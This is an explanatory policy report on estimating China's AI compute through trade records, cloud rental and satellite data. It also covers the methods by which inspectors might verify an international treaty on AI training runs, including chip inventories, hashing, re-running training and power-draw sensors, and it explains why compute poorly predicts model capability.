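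Unlike nuclear plants, the Chinese and Taiwanese customs services keep different kinds of records. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through a third country appears only in China's figures for this trade. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, but Nanos and colleagues think many were AI servers, because those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each.

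Nanos and colleagues also say that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, that is about 1.1 million chips. This is well above Epoch AI's central estimate, but the figure also covers most of 2026.

Paper records can show how chips reach a country as well as how many do. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace restricted chips to Chinese users, including through purchases by universities.

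### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting one in a foreign data centre and sending it work over the internet. Until November 2026 this was generally legal, as long as neither the chip's owner nor the owner's parent company was headquartered in China.

Rented chips are the largest item in ChinaTalk's total and the hardest to count, because cloud companies don't disclose their customers. ChinaTalk asked the four biggest American ones what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would answer. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is roughly what remains in American-owned clouds after subtracting what American AI developers rent, not a forecast. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026),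 a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, gives 1 million for 2026 and projects 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can train large models on these chips, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centres. This is not a strong objection. The chips in a training run must exchange data with one another very quickly, but they can all be in the same building in Malaysia. Progress reports would reach the developer in Beijing a fraction of a second later, which would not hold up the training.

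On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting this kind of remote access (Kurland 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). The rule may reduce renting, but it could also make any renting that continues harder to measure, because illegal tenants have more reason than legal ones to hide behind shell companies.

### Data centres, power and cooling

A large data centre is as hard to hide as a missile silo. It takes many months to build, it can't move, and it needs power lines and cooling equipment. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that commercial satellites can show details less than a metre across, enough to identify specialised cooling units. Infrared cameras can also detect the heat from the chips.

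Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves as heat, so an analyst can estimate its power use from its cooling equipment. For example, if a satellite image shows 60 chillers that can each remove 2 megawatts (MW) of heat, and a sixth of them are spares, the site can run at about 100 MW. Records from the electricity grid would give a better figure, but a foreign government might have to steal them. Wasil and colleagues think power measurements may be too imprecise to reveal anything but large violations.

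A government could put a data centre underground or pump its heat into a lake. It could build one inside a power station, where extra heat and cables would not stand out, or divide the chips among many smaller sites.

Analysts can also use electricity demand to check whether a buyer's story is plausible. Grunewald reports that a Bangkok company received about $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers, which would have needed more than 100 MW. All the data centres in Thailand together have only a few hundred MW. Analysts could therefore suspect, without tracking the shipments, that the servers had gone elsewhere.

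Outsiders can infer less about what is inside a data centre than about what is inside a silo. A silo holds one missile, which belongs to the country it stands in and is usually of a type that country has tested in view of foreign radars. A data centre in Malaysia may contain American chips that belong to a Singaporean company and do work for Alibaba, as some of Megaspeed's chips did. Bresnick (2026) warns in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure is also helping Chinese models to spread.

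Even in the United States, owning chips is not the same as using them, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separately estimates how much compute five leading developers use. Epoch AI also finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers.

MIRI's *Summary*, from a research institute that favours an international halt to advanced AI, suggests that changes in a site's power use over time could help to distinguish training from inference. But analysts would first need sample workloads from inside the site to learn how each affects power use.

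### From a satellite image to a training run

An analyst who has estimated a site's power at 100 MW and assumes its chips are H100s can then estimate the largest model its owner could have trained there.

1. An H100 draws about 0.7 kW, and its share of the cooling, networking and other equipment roughly doubles that to 1.4 kW. The site can therefore hold 100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW, or about 71,000 chips.
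2. Each can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, which makes 7.1 × 10^19 for the whole site.
3. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they might achieve 40 per cent of this in practice, or 2.9 × 10^19.
4. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

A satellite can't show which chips the building contains, and newer ones would change the answer. Nvidia's B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. If each B200 needs 2 kW, including its share of other equipment, the site can power only 50,000 of them, but they perform about 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP in the same 90 days, 75 per cent more than the H100s would.

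The calculation uses five uncertain figures: the site's power, the power per chip, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the chips achieve, and the length of the run. The table shows how the answer changes if some of these figures are wrong by a factor of two and all the errors push it in the same direction.

| Figures wrong by a factor of two | Lowest total (FLOP) | Highest total (FLOP) |
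|---|---|---|
| One | 1.1 × 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^26 |
| Two | 5.6 × 10^25 | 8.9 × 10^26 |
| Three | 2.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^27 |
| All five | 6.9 × 10^24 | 7.1 × 10^27 |

According to Wasil and colleagues, the largest training runs as of 2024 used about 10^25 FLOP. If all five figures are wrong, the site's owner could have done anywhere from slightly less than one run of that size to about 700.

All five errors are very unlikely to push the estimate in the same direction. If they are independent, some will partly cancel out, and the likely error is a factor of 2 to the power of √5, or about 4.7. The range is then roughly 5 × 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP. Some of the figures are also easier to estimate than others. For example, an analyst who watched the site being built knows when it opened, and a run can't have started before that.

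A bigger uncertainty is whether the chips were training a model at all. The calculation assumes that the whole site worked on one training run for 90 days. If the chips spent that time answering users' questions, the correct figure for training is zero. If the developer linked the site to others, the run could have been larger than this site could support alone.

### Money and staff

American technology companies report their capital spending to investors every quarter. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* puts American companies' spending since 2022 at more than $865 billion and Chinese companies' at about $67 billion, a ratio of 13 to 1. It says the Chinese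 figure may be too low, because state-backed telephone companies and many smaller firms also build data centres.

Spending is hard to compare between countries because the same sum buys different amounts in each, a problem the CIA had with dollars and rubles. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, so a Chinese company that spends $100 million on them may get what an American company would buy for $50 million to $67 million. If labour or land is cheaper, the same company might get more construction for its money. Analysts need far fewer prices for AI than the CIA did for the Soviet Union, but black-market prices are among the hardest to learn.

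Outsiders can count researchers from published papers, company websites and job histories, but they learn little about what those researchers can do. James Lewis writes in an essay for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, that American companies employ twice as many AI researchers as Chinese ones. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, reports on a Stanford study that found far fewer experts moving to the United States. Such a drop suggests that the American advantage may be shrinking.

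Lewis argues that there are so many AI statistics, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that one can support any story by selecting carefully. In earlier arms races, Lewis says, one could simply count battleships or missiles. The missile gap shows that counting missiles was harder than this suggests, but the American services at least agreed on what to count.

### What the US government is counting

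In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored almost as well on benchmarks as the best American models. A senior White House official accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. Within weeks the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, began a review. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, citing Bloomberg, reports that officials were drawing up two lists, one of countries from which smugglers send chips to China and one of countries where Chinese companies rent them. Officials could use these lists to decide where to look, but neither list gives the number of chips.

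City Journal reports that the bureau has only 12 export control officers abroad, including two for China and one for all of Southeast Asia. By comparison, the Allies had about 400 officers inspecting Germany in the 1920s. An agreement with China also limits checks on exported goods to the first 180 days after shipment, instead of the usual five years. A buyer in China could keep its chips at the declared address for six months and then move them without risking an inspection.

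## How could inspectors check what AI chips were used for?

Suppose the United States and China promised to declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP. President Biden set the same threshold for reports by American developers in a 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in 2025. A Chinese company then declares that it carried out a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days in a data centre with 71,000 H100s. Inspectors would have to check that this run happened as declared and that the company did not secretly carry out a second one. A treaty that capped the size of training runs, such as the one Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose, would need the same checks.

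Much of the research on such checks builds on two works from 2023. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should regularly save a record of the weights they hold, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account of its training. Baker compared AI treaties with nuclear arms control and concluded that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying a nuclear one, if governments prepared well in advance. Since then, researchers have begun to test parts of these proposals on real chips. Many want to put the monitoring equipment outside the chips, because no government would trust a chip that another might have altered.

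*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. As with nuclear safeguards, the layers have to show that a declaration is correct and complete.

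### Counting the chips

The inspection would start with an inventory, as nuclear material accounting does. The treaty would first have to define which chips count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, covers specialised AI chips but not ordinary processors or consumer graphics cards. According to MIRI, if governments let them in, inspectors could almost immediately start counting chips, checking for tampering and installing cameras, using existing technology.

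Chips are easier to account for than plutonium, because they are separate objects and a violation takes many of them. At 40 per cent of its top speed, an H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time needs about 32,000 H100s. That number is the nearest equivalent to a significant quantity of plutonium. Inspectors could pick 300 chips at random from the company's list of 71,000. If they found all 300, they could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 700 on the list were missing. Those 700 would take 11 years to perform 10^26 FLOP.

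Inspectors can't use the inventory to find unlisted chips. Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which would be enough for 20 such runs at once.

Inspectors could also help verify a chip's location by having a server send it a message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. The owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, and MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from today's chips and use it to sign replies from somewhere else.

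### Recording what the chips did

Inspectors next need a record of what the company used the chips for, but the company won't give them its weights or data. It can instead give them hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from files. Changing one digit of a file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. If the company hands over a hash today and shows the file to a trusted computer next month, that computer can check whether anyone has changed the file in between, much as a seal shows whether anyone has opened a container of nuclear material.

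In Shavit's design, the chips themselves would make these records. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), MIRI's Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart rated this as moderately feasible and one to five years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes another proposal, which would add a second processor in a tamper-proof case to count the computation and record hashes of the training data.

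Baker and colleagues think records made on the chip would give inspectors the clearest view of its work. Some of the necessary security features are already common because companies use them to keep out hackers, but a treaty needs chips that can resist a government. The Chinese company might suspect the American designer of building in a way to spy on it, and American inspectors might suspect the company of altering the chips. Designers of information barriers for nuclear warheads faced the same problem. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by the researcher Naci Cankaya, notes that after three decades the designers had produced no electronics that both sides could trust, except the simplest kinds.

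*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) avoids this problem with a device on the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world.

1. The device copies all the data going in or out, calculates hashes of it, and sends only the hashes to the inspectors.
2. A glass splitter, which contains no electronics, gives the company an identical copy of the outgoing signal. The company calculates the same hashes itself and confirms that nothing else has left.
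3. The company stores the original data.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random, and the company has to produce the data behind them.

In Cankaya's draft, the company takes this data to a sealed room inside its own data centre. The room contains one computer that the company trusts and another that the inspectors trust. Both check the data against the hashes, re-run the work and look for violations. They release a verdict only if they agree, and the inspectors never see the data.

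The device couldn't stop a secret training run, but it would make it hard to get the finished model out of the building unnoticed. To observe training directly, inspectors would also need taps on the much faster connections between the chips. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. The target in Cankaya's draft is for the full system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

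### Re-running a sample

A training run consists of many steps. In each one, the computer runs a batch of data through the model and adjusts the model's weights. To check a step, inspectors need the weights from before the step, the batch of data and the code. They repeat the calculation on a computer they trust and compare the result with the company's record.

This also shows how much computation a step takes. If the company declares 100,000 steps and each sampled step needs about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, the run took about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Without this check, a company could exaggerate the size of its declared run to account for chip time spent on a secret one.

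Sampling works much as it did for tanks and warheads. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding a false one, however many records there are. If only one in 81,000 were false, the chance would be 4 per cent, so sampling is a poor way to look for a flaw planted with a few pieces of data. But a company would have to falsify a large share of its records to disguise a second large run, and random checks would probably detect that.

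Inspectors who repeat a calculation may not get the same result, even if the developer reported it honestly. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two runs of the same procedure from different random starting weights produce different and equally valid models. If inspectors start from the recorded weights and use the same data, they can reproduce a few steps, but small differences remain because computers round their results. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. AI chips add up millions of numbers at once, and different chips do so in different orders.

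Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues removed these differences in *OPEN-1B* (2026) by fixing the order of every calculation. Their company, Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 H100s in about four weeks. Anyone can re-run any of the roughly 81,000 training steps on a single graphics card or ordinary processor and should get exactly the same numbers.

This is the closest anyone has come to the inspection Shavit imagined, but it was slow and small. Training ran at about a fifth of the speed of a well-optimised version on the same chips, and calculating a hash after every step slowed it by about a further fifth. At a fifth of the speed, the Chinese company's 90-day run would take 450 days. Training Open-1B used only about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, or about one 25,000th of the treaty threshold, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each piece of text. Gensyn published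 all the data and weights, so the project did not test whether inspectors could re-run training without learning secrets.

Inspectors could instead accept small rounding differences, which would spare the company most of this cost. *DiFR* (2025) does this for inference. The inspector runs a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed and compares the copy's choice of words with the operator's. Within 300 tokens (pieces of words), the method could almost perfectly detect an operator who had secretly substituted a compressed version of the model. This tolerance would do little to weaken the treaty's rule, because rounding differences can't conceal a missing 10^26 FLOP.

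Cryptography might eventually let inspectors check a computation without being given anything to re-run. The Chinese commentator Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, writes that it can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. For inference, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes milliseconds where earlier ones took minutes, because it checks a few random parts of the calculation and establishes only approximate correctness. Training involves far more computation, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still lists proofs of training as needing research and development.

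### Looking for work that nobody declared

Re-running can confirm the declared run, but inspectors also have to rule out a second one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, calls this the "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims. At a declared site, inspectors could use a version of the nuclear accounting formula:

Undeclared work = work the chips did − declared work

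Suppose the company declares 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP of inference as well as its training run, for a total of 2.1 × 10^26. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, they did about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and the difference of about 0.1 × 10^26 is far below the threshold. If they ran at 60 per cent, they did 3.3 × 10^26, and the undeclared 1.2 × 10^26 would be enough for a second run that the company should have declared. The inspectors therefore need to know how close to top speed the chips ran.

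Every operation on a chip uses energy, so inspectors might try to check a company's declared work with a power meter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this on Nvidia A100 chips. Even in a single number format, one operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. If a company declares a trillion operations, inspectors have to accept any reading up to 2.19 joules. If the declared work took only 1.10 joules, the other 1.09 joules could have powered undeclared work.

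In the worst case, inspectors using a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs faster. The 116 per cent is an upper limit, but in a test Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41 per cent. They then calculated how far the limit would fall if inspectors knew more. The last column of the table applies their percentages to the 71,000 H100s, which could perform about 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at top speed. The results are only a rough illustration, because H100s may behave differently from A100s.

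| What inspectors know or assume | Hidden work they can't rule out | At the example site in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Power use and number format | 116% | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| Also the energy that the declared work needs, from re-running it | 34% | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| Also that hidden work resembles a real AI model | 7.1% | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| Also that the chips never cooled down completely | 5.9% | 3.3 × 10^25 |

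Only the last two rows are below the threshold, and only over 90 days. Over a year, even 5.9 per cent would add up to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. For the lower three rows, inspectors would also need to know the chip's clock speed, which they currently have no reliable way to observe. Power readings can therefore support the accounts but can't replace re-running, just as cameras support plutonium measurements but don't replace them.

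### Recognising training from its power use

Inspectors could also use power readings to tell what kind of work a chip is doing. A chip training a model periodically stops to update the weights, which briefly lowers its power use, while inference involves no updates. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it.

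They then tried to disguise training in four ways, and tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from examples of the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, but the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looked for the dip in power raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so they would have delayed a cheater even when they went undetected.

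A detector trained on known kinds of cheating may miss new ones. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) therefore used recordings of an H200 GPU's supply current during permitted work only, and had software flag anything else. The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples of training, including disguised training. In a continuous test it caught all 188 hidden bursts, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. An alarm shows only that the work was undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but does not itself prove a violation.

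One false alarm every 8.8 hours is too many for a large site. If each of 71,000 chips had its own sensor with the same error rate, inspectors would receive about 8,000 false alarms an hour. The method also depends on honest recordings of permitted work. When training made up about 5 per cent of the recordings Kimpson used to set the alarm level, the software stopped detecting one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Checking warheads against reference warheads has the same weakness. Inspectors would have to watch the company make the recordings and later test the system with known examples of training.

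Monitoring the whole building would need far fewer sensors. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this and found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs in five minutes, with a 1 per cent rate of false alarms. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small experiments, training with this disguise took roughly two to four times as much computation to reach the same result. Nobody had tried the method on a real data centre, where other machinery with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

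### What the checks could leak

The same sensors could help inspectors steal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out the design and weights of AI models, and to reconstruct users' text. Neither they nor Kimpson measured how much their recordings would reveal to an inspector, so these tests don't show whether a company could safely allow the sensors.

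Slower sensors would probably reveal less. Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million readings a second, but their software did almost as well when they kept only one reading in 256. A treaty could specify the slowest sensor that is still good enough, as the INF negotiators did with the device that checked missiles leaving the Soviet plant.

Cankaya's draft identifies a way for a small amount of information to leak from the sealed room. The inspectors' computer could be set up to give a wrong answer, which would block the verdict. The inspectors would learn one bit, a yes or no, from whether this happened. The draft proposes an agreed limit on such faults. One bit is far less information than a model's weights contain, but an inspector who could choose the question might still learn something valuable, such as whether the company had used a particular training method.

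### Staff and spies

None of these devices can find a data centre that inspectors don't know about. To find one, inspectors would need the kinds of outside evidence that nuclear inspectors use, such as satellite images, trade records, tips from intelligence agencies and accounts from people who know about the project.

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple to set up, but can't say how well they would work. That would depend on how many people knew about the violation and how loyal they were. If each person who knew had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87 per cent with 200 people and 18 per cent with 20. A government would choose staff it trusted and threaten anyone who talked.

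The six layers may be less independent than claimed, because employees too loyal or too frightened to report a secret run will probably also lie in an interview. Sensors and intercepted messages do not depend on those employees' honesty, so a technical layer and a human one are more likely to make up for each other's failures than two human layers are.

### What is ready?

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, divides verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. It describes the three as complementary and notes that some mechanisms are more mature than others. Inspections, interviews and whistleblowers fit most naturally under oversight, re-running and cryptography under proof, and sensors, taps and secure chips under infrastructure. Oversight could start soonest, while the other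 two still need work before they could resist cheating by a determined government.

| Component | Nearest nuclear equivalent | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at declared sites | Material accounting | Possible now, with access |
| Chips that prove their location | Unique identifiers on missiles | Possible, but today's chips are not secure enough |
| Records of weights made by the chips | Seals and cameras | Proposed |
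| Network taps that report only hashes | Seals and cameras | Ordinary taps exist; version for rival states designed but not built |
| Re-running inference | Laboratory analysis of samples | Methods exist; pilot under way |
| Re-running training | Laboratory analysis of samples | Shown on one small public run |
| Cryptographic proofs of training | Zero-knowledge warhead checks | In research |
| Power sensors on chips | Radiation detectors | Tested on single chips |
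| Power meters for whole sites | Remote monitoring | Simulated |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Checks for completeness | Available, with uncertain effect |

Two companies have begun testing several of these parts together. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing is running a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

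## Why does computing power not settle what an AI system can do?

Even if inspectors could confirm that a training run used exactly 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, they wouldn't know what the resulting model could do, because compute is only a proxy for ability. Baker and colleagues concede that proving a developer stayed below a compute limit doesn't prove that the limit addresses the danger governments had in mind.

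### The case for counting compute

Developers have improved models' performance on many kinds of task largely by using more compute, which lets them train larger models on more data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year.

Progress has also been regular. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. On this scale the best models improved roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year, although the method used no information about dates or compute.

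Compute also affects who can compete. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) observes that developers use most of their compute for experiments, so a developer with more compute can try more ideas. In 2025 the American company Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Epoch AI concludes that clever methods can make up for part of such a gap, but probably not all of it.

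A government that knew only how much compute two countries had could therefore guess reasonably well which had the better models. It is much harder to say what a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can do, because the answer keeps changing.

### More efficient training

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Better designs and cleaner data raise it. If efficiency triples each year, a result that once took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10^25, two years later. A treaty that covered runs above 10^26 FLOP would no longer cover the run that produces it.

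The threefold rate comes from research published in 2024, and most newer estimates are higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a rate of about six for modern models. In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI, lead author of the benchmark study, guessed that the rate was about ten, with an 80 per cent chance that it was between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any developer has needed to reach each level of ability and finds that this amount halves about every two months.

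The table shows how much compute it would take at each rate, two years later, to reproduce a result that first took 10^26 FLOP, or about 32,000 H100s running for 90 days.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed two years later (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.5 × 10^25 | 8,000 |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10^24 | 320 |
| 50× | 4.0 × 10^22 | 13 |
| 60× | 2.8 × 10^22 | 9 |

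Unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability shrinks tenfold every year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects that governments would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. If a single consumer graphics card could eventually train a dangerous model, controlling computing power would probably become infeasible.

All these rates are uncertain. Published estimates run from 1.1 to 300 times a year, because analysts often don't know how much compute a model took and most benchmarks are useful for only a short time. One of Ho's papers assumed that all developers were equally efficient at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was.

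The source of the gains also matters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If new methods help large runs most, someone with a small hidden cluster will gain less from them than the table suggests. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so nobody has shown that the pattern holds at the scale a treaty would cover. Ho also attributes much of the progress to better data, which a small cluster can use too.

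### Training after the main run

Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pre-training. They then improve the model in further stages, called post-training. One of these is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that succeeded.

Post-training can make a model more capable than one trained with more compute. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model (Epoch AI's *AI software progress*). On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a gap equal to about a year of progress.

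Later training can also take very little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training. For a model pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP, that is less than 10^24 FLOP, which 320 H100s could supply in 90 days. A treaty could require developers to add up all the compute that went into a model, but *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that companies don't necessarily keep track of the exact total.

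### More computation for each answer

A user can also get better results from a finished model by using more compute on each answer. The model may reason at length before it replies, or make many attempts and keep the best. Suppose it solves a certain problem one time in ten, and a program can recognise a correct solution. With 22 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90 per cent.

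*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra compute at inference could make a model from below a training threshold as capable as one from above it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the efficient amount of inference for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP at around 10^11 FLOP per request, and says a developer might raise that a thousandfold, to 10^14. A million requests would then take 10^20 FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the training compute, which inspectors adding up a data centre's work would hardly notice.

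With many current techniques, performance stops improving after a certain point, however much inference compute the user adds. Barnett also notes that if a dangerous result needed a very large amount of inference, perhaps only big sites that inspectors already monitored could supply it. But according to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing legal compute threshold counts training, and none imposes any duty on inference.

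### Learning from another model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the original model's ability with 3 per cent of the compute. Epoch AI thinks the reduction in compute is smaller across a broad range of tasks, perhaps several-fold, and that more ability is lost as the new model gets smaller. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model answered 71.5 per cent of questions correctly on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Models distilled from R1 scored 62.1 per cent with 32 billion weights and 33.8 per cent with 1.5 billion.

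Distillation makes compute totals a less reliable measure of ability because the compute used to train the stronger model appears only in its own developer's total. If an American company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and a Chinese company uses that model's outputs to train its own with 10^25 FLOP, inspectors in China will correctly record 10^25, even though some of the Chinese model's ability came from the American run.

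How often this happens is in dispute. Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, alleged in July 2026 that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Both accusers have an interest in explaining Chinese progress this way. Distillation mainly helps a developer catch up, and American companies could make it harder by keeping their best models to themselves.

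### Copying the weights

Someone who copies a model's weights gets all of its ability without having to train it. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which would take a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second. Stealing plutonium reduces the owner's stock, and the owner's records may show the loss, but copying a file leaves the original in place. For the same reason, a state that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove that no copies were left.

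Training a leading model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running a copy of it might take only a few.

A country that has never trained a large model can often download one instead of stealing it, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. These "open-weight" models were on average four months behind the best closed ones in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI's index of ability.

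### Similar ability, different compute

The same index shows that compute and ability are now only loosely linked. It sets GPT-5's score at 150, and about 8 points separate GPT-5 from its successor, GPT-5.5.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
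| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Grok 4 took about 120 times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3.2, but their scores are too close to tell apart. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Both Chinese models are below it but score at least 20 points higher than GPT-4, which is above it.

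Timing explains part of the difference. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the five months between Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 account for a factor of about 2.5, which leaves a factor of almost 50 unexplained by timing. Epoch AI suspects that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 are a fairer comparison. GPT-5 took 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, or about four times as much after a similar adjustment for timing. Yutong Zhang, president of Kimi's developer, Moonshot, told the World Economic Forum that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to focus on research and efficiency (Fortune 2026).

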